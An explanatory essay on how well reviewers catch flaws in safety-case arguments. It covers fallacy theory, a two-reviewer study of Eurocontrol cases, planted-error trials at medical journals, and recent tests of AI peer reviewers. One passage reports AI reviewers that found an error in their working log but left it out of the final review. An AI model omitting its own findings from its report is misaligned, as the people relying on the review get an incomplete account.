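Suppose the bus company writes that its gate meets a standard for powered gates and is therefore safe. This argument depends on the premise that a dangerous gate would probably fail the standard. The premise is plausible if the standard limits how hard a gate may press on a soft object and someone measured the force on this gate. If the standard covers only the wiring, the premise is false, because a correctly wired gate can still crush someone. Even a relevant standard can be too lenient, so the company should also be able to cite the accident record of gates that met it.

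For an appeal to expert judgement, the extra premise is that the expert would probably have noticed a problem and reported it. Boudry and colleagues suggest looking at the expert's field, track record, and the number of other experts who agree or disagree. A reviewer may also ask who paid the expert. Boudry and colleagues defend such questions as fair grounds for scrutinizing the opinion more closely, but not for rejecting it outright, although textbooks often class them as personal attacks. Ariel, in *The Fallacy Guide*, cites the philosopher Douglas Walton's further condition that the people arguing lack reasonable access to the information themselves. By this standard, an engineer's opinion that a beam will hold is a poor substitute for a load test that the company could run in an afternoon. QinetiQ had plenty of expertise, but it hadn't read BAE Systems' reports when it signed off the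 Nimrod safety case, so its approval provided almost no evidence.

An appeal to service history needs several premises. The old system must match the new one in design and use, which was not true of the Nimrod after its modifications. It must also have been in service long enough for a fault to show, and people must have reported the faults that did show. For example, suppose a dangerous design of gate would have injured three people, on average, during its years in service. If staff report every injury, the chance of a clean record is $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, so a clean record is good evidence that the design is not that dangerous. If they report only one injury in ten, the chance is $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$, and a clean record is very weak evidence.

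### The fallacy fork

Boudry and colleagues argue from examples like these that fallacy labels do more harm than good. They describe a dilemma, the "Fallacy Fork". If a critic defines a fallacy strictly, the reasoning is certainly bad but hardly anyone uses it. Few people believe that whenever one event follows another, the earlier one must have caused the later one. If the critic loosens the definition to fit what people really say, it also covers a lot of good reasoning. Someone who feels sick soon after eating wild mushrooms is right to suspect the mushrooms. How strongly to suspect them depends on how often the person feels sick anyway and how easily people mistake toxic mushrooms for edible ones, neither of which is part of the fallacy's definition.

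The fork applies even to the formal fallacy about the bus company's gate. If a light touch rarely trips the motor's overload switch, an engineer who sees the gate reverse can reasonably conclude that the pressure strip *probably* works.

It also applies to much of the list of 33. The exemption for arguments from ignorance that cite a "sufficiently-exhaustive search" makes the definition accurate, but the reviewer still has to decide what is sufficient, which is the hard part. Reviewers can apply other names on the list, such as "unjustified comparison" and "insufficient sample size", only after deciding that the comparison is unjustified or the sample too small.

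Other fallacies are much less vulnerable to the fork. If "tested" changes its meaning halfway through an argument, or an engineer defines a "safe state" as whatever state the controller enters, the author has to rewrite the argument regardless of the facts. The fork is also no defence of Eurocontrol's case for its flight-crew training, because bad training can be specified as fully as good training.

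In *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, Govier (1987), whose textbook was one of the five sources for the list of 33, had already defended the category against earlier sceptics. She accepts that fallacies are difficult to identify, because the critic has to show that the author really reasoned in the way alleged, that this reasoning is mistaken, and that the mistake is of a type that recurs and tends to fool people. But she denies that this difficulty means there are no fallacies.

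Some of the sceptics Govier answered were logicians who thought formal validity was all a critic needed. Two of them dismissed an argument because it had the form "A; B; therefore not C", which is invalid. Govier replied with an argument about a table: it is brown, nothing brown is green, so it is not green. This argument has the same form if one letter stands for each sentence, yet its conclusion must be true if its premises are. So critics who rely on form can also raise false alarms.

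The dispute is partly about how generously to read an author. Boudry and colleagues point out that people routinely leave sensible premises unstated, and that a critic who ignores them attacks a weaker argument than the one intended. Govier favours only modest charity, and thinks critics should not presume that other people are basically rational. In a safety case there is good reason to side with Govier, because stating the argument is the author's job. If an author claims that no other hazards exist and mentions no search for them, a reviewer who assumes there was one has filled a gap that the author should have filled. A reviewer can fairly report that gap even if a record of the search is found later.

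Boudry and colleagues also propose using what philosophers know about fallacies to prompt questions, which suits safety reviews well. A reviewer who writes "argument from ignorance" in the margin makes an accusation that may be wrong. Asking "What search did you do, and would it have found a hazard like this?" is useful whether or not the argument is fallacious, because the author can either describe the search or admit there wasn't one. Boudry and colleagues would drop the labels altogether, but a reviewer who doesn't know the fallacy is less likely to think of the question.

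### Students who saw fallacies everywhere

Boudry came to his view partly through teaching. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, he describes giving students the standard list of fallacies and asking them to find examples in newspaper articles or political debates. They began to see fallacies everywhere and stopped engaging with the substance of the arguments. Most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. When Boudry tried the exercise himself, he found almost no fallacies, and after a few years he stopped assigning it.

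This is one teacher's recollection, without counts, and the assignment rewarded students for finding something. One reader commented that the students saw fallacies everywhere because fallacies *are* everywhere. Still, the anecdote is a reasonable warning, because a safety reviewer given a list of 33 fallacies and told to find flaws is in a similar position to the students.

Nobody has settled how common fallacies are. *Are Fallacies Frequent?* (Dufour, 2023) reviews the attempts to find out. The logician Erik Krabbe counted 26 fallacies in a 50-minute debate between a Dutch vice-premier and a union leader, but he counted any move that made the disagreement harder to resolve. Gary Jason found roughly 40 to 50 in each of two political debates, and Marie Secor replied that some of them were not fallacies. An anonymous teacher claimed to have found more than 15 kinds in the first three minutes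 of a speech by Donald Trump. One example was a remark about the size of the crowd, which the teacher treated as an argument that a popular candidate must be a good one.

Each count depends on how the counter defines a fallacy, and political debates may be unusual. A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of arguments in the speech. Dufour concludes that how common fallacies are needs more research. Sceptics often cite the artificial examples in textbooks as a sign that real ones are scarce, but Ariel suggests that the textbooks may be at fault, since their writers tend to prefer invented cases. Boudry has replied that readers wrote to tell him how common fallacies are but gave hardly any real examples.

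### What false alarms cost

For a reviewer of a given skill, objections are more likely to be correct when flaws are common. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed steps and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. In a safety argument of 100 steps with 30 flawed, the reviewer would on average make 24 correct objections and 7 mistaken ones, so about 77% of the objections would be correct. If only 5 steps were flawed, the same reviewer would average 4 correct objections and 9.5 mistaken ones, so only about 30% would be correct.

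Each mistaken objection takes time, because somebody has to find the relevant evidence and write a reply. It can also damage the safety case if the author deletes a sound argument to satisfy the reviewer. And authors who have answered many bad objections may not look closely at the next one. Similarly, nuisance alarms at Guam led officials to disable most of a warning system that would have worked.

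A missed flaw can cost lives, though, so reviewers should tolerate a fair number of false alarms. Let $p$ be the probability that a suspicious step is really flawed, $C_m$ the cost of missing a flaw and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Raising the doubt is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a missed flaw is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer should speak up whenever the probability of a flaw is above about 2%. A misplaced question does less harm than a mistaken allegation of fallacy, which is another reason to ask a question first. But this calculation treats each objection separately, and the loss of credibility grows as mistaken objections accumulate.

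An experiment on reviewers has to include sound arguments as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would score 100%. In a hypothetical test with ten of each, Anna objects to nine of the flawed arguments and eight of the sound ones, while Ben objects to seven of the flawed arguments and one of the sound ones. If the test had used only flawed arguments, Anna would have seemed the better reviewer, with a detection rate of 90% against Ben's 70%, even though she can barely tell flawed arguments from sound ones.

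Learning a list of fallacies could make people more suspicious without making them more accurate, as Boudry thought had happened to his students. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would mark which of a set of safety arguments were fallacious. To tell greater accuracy from greater suspicion, the experimenters would also have to count objections to the sound arguments.

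To test whether reviewers can tell fallacies from sound arguments, the sound arguments must also look suspicious. Few people would object to "the gate weighs 300 kilograms, because we put it on a scale". A better test would use pairs, such as two claims that no other hazard exists, one supported by a thorough search and the other by a lack of complaints. Several experts would also need to agree beforehand on which arguments are sound, since even the two reviewers of the Swiss case had to talk it over before they agreed.

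## What has been measured about reviewers of safety arguments?

No published experiment appears to have given a group of reviewers a safety argument with known flaws and counted how many each person found. The closest is the 2006 study of three safety cases, because Greenwell and colleagues reported the two reviewers' results separately. However, both reviewers co-wrote the study, and nobody knew beforehand how many flaws the arguments contained. The other direct evidence is even weaker, consisting mainly of an experiment on how people write safety arguments, user evaluations of a review tool, and interviews.

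### How little two reviewers agreed

The study calls the reviewers A and B. Their separate scores, for the flaws that both later accepted as real, were:

| Safety case | Only A marked it | Only B marked it | Both marked it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 11 | 14 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste repository | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| **All three** | **19** | **18** | **8** | **45** |

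Reviewer A marked 15 flaws in the vertical separation case and Reviewer B marked 18, but they had only 4 in common. In the whole-airspace study they marked 10 and 8, again with 4 in common. Overall they agreed on 8 of the 45 flaws, or 18%.

The agreement on vertical separation is weaker than it looks, because all four flaws that both reviewers marked were instances of one inference that Eurocontrol repeated 15 times. Elsewhere in those nine pages of diagrams, A marked 11 flaws and B marked 3, with none in common. For example, each reviewer objected to two pieces of ambiguous or misleading wording, but not to the same two.

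Reviewers A and B did better on the whole airspace. Both noticed that the two arguments ignored what happens between regions. B objected to both pieces of wording that A had objected to, but also to four others. Only A marked any irrelevant material or missing evidence.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the reviewers chose to write down. A marked the first few instances of the repeated inference and then chose to ignore the rest, while B marked all 15. If the repeated inference counts as one flaw, the three cases contained 31 different flaws, of which A found 24 (77%) and B found 12 (39%). These percentages probably overstate the detection rates, because they leave out any flaws that both reviewers missed.

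The reviewers may also have given different names to the same mistake. Graydon points out that one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies, so nobody should expect perfect agreement. If reviewer A called a step "drawing the wrong conclusion" and reviewer B called it "using the wrong reasons", a tally by type could count it twice.

Reviewer A had more training and experience in logic and argument than reviewer B, and Greenwell and colleagues suggest this is one reason A found more kinds of fallacy in the vertical separation case. That is plausible, but comparing two people can't show whether the difference came from training or from patience, interest or reading time.

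The team used two reviewers to get a fuller list of flaws, not to measure agreement. The second reviewer, B, added 18 flaws to the 27 that A found. If B had worked alone, the team would have reported no flaws in the waste repository case.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When two careful reviewers find mostly different flaws, there are probably others that neither found. Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many errors remain in a document after an inspection.

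Let $N$ be the unknown number of flaws, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers that the two reviewers found, and $m$ the number that both found. Suppose B is as likely to find a flaw that A found as a flaw that A missed. Then B's share of A's flaws should be about the same as B's share of all the flaws:

$$\frac{m}{n_A} \approx \frac{n_B}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}.$$

Greenwell and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their counts allow it. For vertical separation and the whole airspace respectively, it gives

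$$\frac{15 \times 18}{4} \approx 68 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20.$$

Since the reviewers found 29 flaws in the first case and 14 in the second, this would mean that they missed about 39 and 6, respectively. The formula gives no estimate for the waste repository case because the reviewers found no flaws in common, so it would divide by zero.

The figure of 68 is only an illustration, because it depends heavily on A's decision to stop marking repeats. Here is the same calculation with the repeated inference treated in four ways:

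| Treatment of the repeated inference | A | B | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reviewers marked it | 15 | 18 | 4 | 68 |
| As if A had marked all 15 instances | 26 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| As a single flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 48 |
| Left out | 11 | 3 | 0 | None |

If A had kept writing down an inference that A had already noticed, the estimate would have fallen from 68 to 31, only two more than the reviewers found. The estimate of 48 isn't reliable either, because it rests on one shared flaw. If one of B's other three flaws had matched one of A's, that estimate would have been 24.

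The estimate of 20 for the whole airspace doesn't have this problem, but the assumption behind the formula looks doubtful there too. B marked all six language flaws but none of the six cases of irrelevant material or missing evidence, whereas A marked all six of those cases but only two of the language flaws. Reviewers who look for different things overlap less than chance would suggest, which makes the formula's total too high. But some flaws are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see, which makes reviewers overlap more than chance would suggest and the total too low. These counts don't show which effect was larger.

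False alarms also distort the estimate. Both reviewers accepted all 14 flaws in the whole-airspace study, but nobody outside the team checked them. If three of the six flaws that only reviewer A marked were mistakes, the estimate would fall from 20 to 14.

A regulator could still use the method as a rough warning. The reviewers would have to work separately, follow the same rule about repeats and agree afterwards on which objections were sound. A small overlap between their objections would be a good reason to ask for a third reviewer, even if the estimated total was too uncertain to quote.

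### The trials announced in 2006

Greenwell and colleagues planned trials with students and engineers to measure how much the list of 33 fallacies improved reviewers' accuracy. They would score the participants' answers and compare a control group with an experimental group.

No paper seems to have reported results from these trials. William Greenwell was a doctoral student at the time, so if the trials took place, his dissertation may be the only record of them. In a later survey, Graydon discusses whether human reviewers overlook fallacies, but the only evidence he cites from the team is the comparison of A and B, so the trials seem to have had little influence.

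The trials would have improved greatly on that comparison, because a control group could have shown whether the list made a difference. But asking participants only whether a whole argument is fallacious or sound is a crude test. For example, a participant might reject an argument about a crane because the word "adequate" is vague, without noticing that the argument relies on a load test of the wrong cable. The answer would still be marked correct. Asking participants to identify the faulty step and explain it would prevent this, though someone would then have to judge the explanations.

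The team would also have needed a lot of people. Suppose reviewers classify 60% of arguments correctly without the list and 75% with it, which would be a large benefit. If each person judged only one argument, the team would need roughly 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving each person 20 arguments would reduce the number of people, but not to a twentieth, because someone who does well on one argument will tend to do well on the others. It is much harder to recruit that many engineers who review safety cases for a living than that many students.

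Even a successful trial would not have shown how reviewers behave at work. Participants who are asked to find the bad arguments in a set of short ones will read them, but QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, and a list of fallacies would not have helped with that problem.

### An experiment on writers and a tool for reviewers

A reviewer's task depends partly on how the author set out the argument. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure, but the abstract does not give the result. Hobbs was concerned about confirmation bias, which he thinks is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to keep out of a safety case.

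His experiment was about writers, so it can't show how many flaws a reviewer would find in either notation. But it bears on why the reviewers in the 2006 study found almost all of the flaws in diagrams rather than prose. Diagrams might make flaws easier to see, or they might lead writers to make worse arguments. Experimenters could separate these explanations by giving half of the reviewers a finished argument as a diagram and the other half the same argument as prose. If diagrams make flaws easier to see, the reviewers given the diagram should find more.

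Yuan and Kelly (2011), at the University of York, say that the established notations help engineers set out a safety argument but give little help to anyone who wants to challenge it. Their paper, *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, describes ten common forms of safety argument and matches them with questions that a reviewer should ask.

One of the ten is an argument from historical data, illustrated with the Nimrod aircraft. Its safety case used in-service records to put the probability of a fuel system leak between one in a million and one in ten million, which counted as "Improbable". The questions for a reviewer include whether the source is credible, whether other sources agree with it and whether the system has been modified since. Haddon-Cave's review had already found problems on all three points. The incident database might not have included every minor leak,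 maintenance staff thought that leaks were far more frequent, and engineers had modified the aircraft to refuel in flight.

Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking these questions might have led to a different hazard rating and prevented the accident. The questions are good, but this example is weak evidence that they work, because Yuan and Kelly illustrated them with criticisms that an inquiry had already made. A fair test would use a safety case whose flaws were not known to the people who wrote the questions.

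Yuan and Kelly also proposed treating a review as a dialogue with rules, in which the engineer defends the argument and the assessor questions it. The York group later built a prototype tool for such dialogues, and user evaluations suggested that the approach was useful. But people might value the tool for keeping their comments in order, even if it doesn't help them find more flaws in the argument. To show that the tool affects detection, a study would need a comparison group that reviewed the same argument without it.

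### What practitioners say about review

Most studies of people who work on safety cases have asked them questions rather than tested them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners from industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail, and compares the results with five earlier interview or questionnaire studies from 2008 to 2022. The six studies had 152 participants in total, but these methods can't measure how often reviewers detect fallacies.

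All 19 practitioners had used some form of review to gain confidence in a safety case, and 16 had been reviewers themselves. Several considered the discussion between authors and reviewers essential. One disagreed with the general enthusiasm and said that people put more trust in peer review "than I'm comfortable with".

The 19 also used "review" in different ways. Five described checking, step by step, whether the lower claims support the higher one. They usually contrasted this with a looser review of spelling, notation or style. A company could therefore truthfully say that three people had reviewed its safety case even if nobody had examined the reasoning. Thorough review might be rare because, as one practitioner explained, looking at every step of a well-developed diagram takes a lot of labour.

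In the interviews, one practitioner described a product whose makers had written a safety case for each release. When they tried deliberately doubting the argument for the first time, they found about 25 problems they had not seen before. They could fix some immediately, but about 12 were difficult. The earlier safety cases had probably been reviewed, since everyone in the study used review.

This suggests that ordinary review can leave many flaws in a safety case for years. But the figure of 25 comes from memory, and the account omits how serious the problems were and how many of the doubts were false alarms. There was also no comparison with a second ordinary review, and a fresh look by any method might have found some of the problems.

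Seventeen of the 19 practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues said that methods for assessing confidence, including review, had helped on past projects. Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, so their sample probably favoured people who take these methods seriously. More importantly, practitioners judge success by the flaws that somebody found, because they don't learn of a missed flaw unless it later causes an accident or turns up by chance.

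### Experiments on formal fallacies and on judgement

Graydon concludes from the comparison of A and B that human reviewers can miss fallacies. But none of the flaws in the three cases was strictly formal, so how well people spot formal fallacies in safety arguments "remains unknown". This matters because some researchers want engineers to translate safety arguments into symbols so that a computer can check them, and the case for doing so is much weaker if human reviewers already catch almost every formal fallacy.

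Graydon proposes an experiment with volunteers. One group reviews an argument for informal fallacies only, and another reviews it for both formal and informal ones. The difference in time shows how much effort a computer would save by taking over the search for formal fallacies. The experimenters also count the formal fallacies that the second group misses, so they would need an argument whose formal fallacies they already knew, either from a computer check or because they had inserted them. He accepts that the results might vary between systems, but thinks data from even one or two would be better than none.

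He also proposes studying how volunteer assessors judge whether evidence is good enough, such as whether timing measurements justify the claim that a program will always meet its deadlines. Usually nobody knows the right answer, so the experimenters can't mark the judgements, but they can compare them. If the judgements differ widely, at least some must be wrong, but similar judgements could be all right or all wrong. Suppose five assessors put the probability that a pump is safe enough at 95%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 15%. A regulator who hired only one of them would be much more or less confident in the pump depending on which one it hired.

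The experimenters would have to record these judgements before the assessors talked to one another. In a different task, two analysts in the study by Diemert and colleagues separately attached detailed labels to passages from the interviews. They agreed on an average of 57% of the labels per passage before discussing their differences, and 97% afterwards. The second figure alone would make the labels seem much easier to apply than they are. The two reviewers in the 2006 study also reached a consensus, and readers can see how they had differed only because the team published their separate scores.

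Graydon's other three proposed experiments would measure how long it takes to translate an argument into symbols, how quickly and accurately managers and engineers can read the result, and whether software reduces the mistakes people make when they fill in a standard template for an argument.

### Do safety cases improve safety?

A reviewer who finds a flaw improves the document, but the system becomes safer only if somebody then changes its design, how people use it or the decision to put it into service. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on the benefits of safety cases and found little empirical evidence. The main work on effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Few safety activities have good evidence behind them, because their effects are so hard to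 measure, and the three don't conclude that safety cases are useless.

One proposed study of aircraft software would compare three ways of justifying its safety: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the standard documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers gained a better understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count the safety events the software caused over five years of operation.

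The first of these measurements is more promising than the second, because safety events are rare. Suppose a fleet developed with hazard logs would average four such events in five years, and an otherwise identical fleet developed with safety cases would average two. Even with this large improvement, the second fleet would have about a 27% chance of having at least as many events as the first (treating each count as a Poisson variable). Researchers would need many fleets or several decades to be confident of the difference.

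Habli and colleagues also want researchers to explain how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, so that they can test each link in the explanation. They suggest that such research might find, for example, a benefit only when a safety case's writers expected a regulator to review it rigorously. A reviewer could then improve a safety case without finding a single flaw, because its writers would have already removed the worst ones. An experiment that counted only the flaws found in the final document would miss this benefit.

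They would prefer experiments in principle but consider case studies more feasible. Justifying the safety of one system is already expensive, and senior managers are unlikely to pay for a second attempt just so that researchers can compare the two. Laboratory conditions can also remove the pressures that shape a real safety case, such as deadlines and the safety team's standing in the company.

These are good reasons not to expect a controlled experiment on a whole aircraft project, but they are less convincing explanations for the lack of experiments on reviewers. Such experiments need only volunteers, some time and an argument to review. Public safety cases are scarce, but Greenwell's team found eight. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of human reviewers on safety arguments between 2024 and 2026, either with Graydon's design or with the one Greenwell's team announced 20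 years ago.

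## How many planted errors do expert reviewers find in other documents?

The two reviewers of the 2006 safety cases found 45 flaws, but nobody knows how many the safety cases contained. Researchers who study the review of scientific papers avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. When they tested hundreds of expert reviewers at medical journals this way, the reviewers reported on average between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

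### Why researchers plant errors

A planted error is a flaw that an experimenter puts into a document to count how many reviewers find it. The experimenter usually takes a paper that has already passed review, edits it and keeps a list of the changes. For example, the edited version might say that doctors chose which patients got a new treatment, although the original trial assigned patients at random. Reviewers then write their reports as usual, and someone checks each report against the list.

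Suppose there are $K$ planted errors and $n$ reviewers, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if reviewer $i$ reports error $j$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} x_{ij} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}$$

are the detection rate of reviewer $i$ and the share of reviewers who find error $j$. Nobody can calculate $d_i$ from an ordinary review, because $K$ is unknown. The values of $e_j$ can expose a kind of error that almost everyone misses, which in an ordinary review would leave no trace.

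A paper with planted errors may also contain real errors that the experimenter didn't notice, and a reviewer gets no credit for finding them. The planted errors may be easier or harder to see than natural ones. The number of planted errors found doesn't measure false alarms, unless the experimenter judges the reviewers' other objections or sends some reviewers a sound version of the paper.

### Three experiments at medical journals

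Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses (25%). The team mainly wanted to know whether anonymity affects reviews, so it hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. One group did not know it was in a study. The groups averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 weaknesses, and the differences were not statistically significant.

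In *The peer review drugs don't work*, published in Times Higher Education, former BMJ editor Richard Smith describes what appears to be the same experiment, but gives the number of reviewers as 300. He says the paper was only 600 words long, no reviewer found more than five errors, and a fifth found none.

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine treatment and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. Of the 262 reviewers at an emergency medicine journal who received it, 203 replied, and they missed about two thirds of the major errors. Most relevant to safety arguments, 68% did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

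The largest of the three experiments was at the BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They chose trials of medical records and communication so that reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow them. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and between 418 and 522 reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study.

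| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | About a third of the major errors |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.58 major (29%) |
| The same, second paper | | 9 major, 5 minor | 2.71 major (30%) |
| The same, third paper | | 9 major, 5 minor | 3.0 major (33%) |

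Reviewers differed widely in how many errors they found. On the first BMJ paper, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. It would have been only about 1.4 ($\sqrt{9 \times 0.29 \times 0.71}$) if every reviewer had independently had the same 29% chance of finding each major error, so some reviewers were more skilled than others, or tried harder. Callaham and colleagues (1998) also found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as those rated poorly.

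#### Did reviewers stop early?

Reviewers may see more errors than they report. Trisha Greenhalgh, who reviewed the paper with eight errors, wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. The experimenters would have counted at most three errors for her, even if she could have found others.

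Some reviewers stop looking for errors once they have decided to reject a paper, which probably explains some of the missing errors but not most of them. If it were the main cause, reviewers who rejected the paper should have reported the fewest errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the BMJ experiment, found instead that they reported more errors than reviewers who did not reject the papers. In the migraine experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance.

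#### Which errors they missed

BMJ reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper reported this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

One explanation is that medical reviewers learn to check how a trial assigned its patients, whereas to judge the context they must think about what lies outside the trial. Spotting the flaw in the example of the drone tested only over an open field also requires thinking about what lies outside the test.

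#### What training changed

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a full-day workshop on judging randomised trials and posted similar materials to a second group for self-study. A third group got no training. They sent out the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third paper about six months later.

| Group | Major errors found in second paper | Major errors found in third paper |
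|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

The groups had started out level, so training helped reviewers find nearly one more error out of nine on the second paper. On the third paper the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for results on the first paper and for multiple tests. The trained reviewers' averages still rose, but the untrained group improved more, perhaps through practice. The highest average in the table is only 37% of the major errors.

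The averages for the later papers may also slightly overstate how well reviewers detect errors. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% of the self-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer for all three papers, so this was an improvement. But the experiment included no sound paper, so a reviewer who had only become more suspicious would have scored just as well on this measure.

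About four in five trained reviewers in each group expected their reviews to improve. This is a reason to be cautious about the interviews in which safety practitioners said that review had helped their projects.

### Newer experiments mostly test software

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, still relies on the older trials for its estimate that human reviewers detect between a quarter and a third of planted errors. Most of the recent planted-error experiments test AI reviewers. They provide little evidence about human reviewers, but they show how much the detection rate depends on which errors the experimenter planted.

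Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together the systems caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak created by deleting information. If human reviewers have the same weakness, they would tend to overlook missing evidence, the most widespread flaw in safety cases. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

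Detection also depends on how blatant the error is. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which covers 357 planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, almost every AI system detected more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Three of the strongest systems still caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while two openly available models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught under 3% of all errors, even in their own field. An experimenter could therefore produce a high or low detection rate by choosing different errors.

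The best AI reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught the single planted error in only 27% of 115 papers. In some of the failures, the software had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. As with Greenhalgh's report, a count based on the final text understates how many errors the reviewer found.

A planted error may also turn out not to be an error. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used software to plant one flaw in each of 1,858 descriptions of machine-learning experiments, typically by changing about 2% of the text. They had people with graduate training in the field check a sample, and estimated that 86% of the items were valid. A reviewer who raised no objection to the other 14% might have been right. Experimenters who plant flaws in safety arguments would need a similar check.

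### Can people recognise short fallacies?

Reviewers who can recognise a bad argument may still miss an error in a medical paper because they don't know enough statistics or skip a paragraph. Psychologists have tested more directly whether people recognise bad arguments, using arguments of a sentence or two.

In *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy?*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022) asked 58 Finnish volunteers to call arguments "strong" or "weak" by moving a mouse to a button. One of the fallacies was "Petting cats relieves stress. Hence, cat owners are more easygoing than other people". After 60 arguments, the experimenters told 30 volunteers to follow their first impressions and the other 28 to think as carefully as they could, then showed them 60 more. The analysis used only the 53 fallacies and 29 reasonable arguments on which three experts broadly agreed.

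The volunteers made few mistakes under either instruction. Those who followed first impressions became about 32% faster, and their error rate rose by three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Those who thought carefully took about 6% longer, and their error rate did not change. They also did not change their minds more often, judging by how far they moved the mouse towards the other button.

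Volunteers' mouse movements strayed more before wrong answers than before correct ones. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri take this as a sign that people who accept a fallacy often partly notice that it is weak. On this view, people judge simple arguments well largely by intuition, without needing slow thought to correct a bad first impression.

Careful thought may still help safety reviewers. The volunteers were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, and 6% more time is less than one second on an argument that takes about ten. The experimenters also removed the 38 arguments that at least one expert found hard to assess or on which experts disagreed. Reviewers of safety cases meet many arguments of that kind, although including the 38 did not change the experiment's conclusions.

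Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri describe earlier experiments with more worrying results. When researchers asked people to judge whether reasons supported a claim, many judged whether the statements were plausible instead. People who had to write counterarguments likewise tended to attack the truth of the premises rather than their link to the conclusion. Reviewers who did the same would miss the flaw in Eurocontrol's training argument, whose premises may all have been true.

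#### The effect of a label

A reader's judgement can also depend on who seems to have written the argument. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans a short introduction to fallacies and asked each to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments were fallacious. The experimenters showed every group the same comments but told different groups that the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help. A fifth group saw no label.

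| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI help | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human help | 2.59 |
| None | 2.40 |

People rated the sound comments at about 3.8 whatever the label, but the gap between sound and fallacious comments fell from about 1.4 points to about 0.5 when the label named a human as the main author. Readers in the two groups with such labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically.

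The labels made little difference to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the models rated sound comments about 0.7, 1.2 and 0.7 points higher than fallacious ones, respectively, so people who saw no label separated good reasoning from bad at least as well as any of the models.

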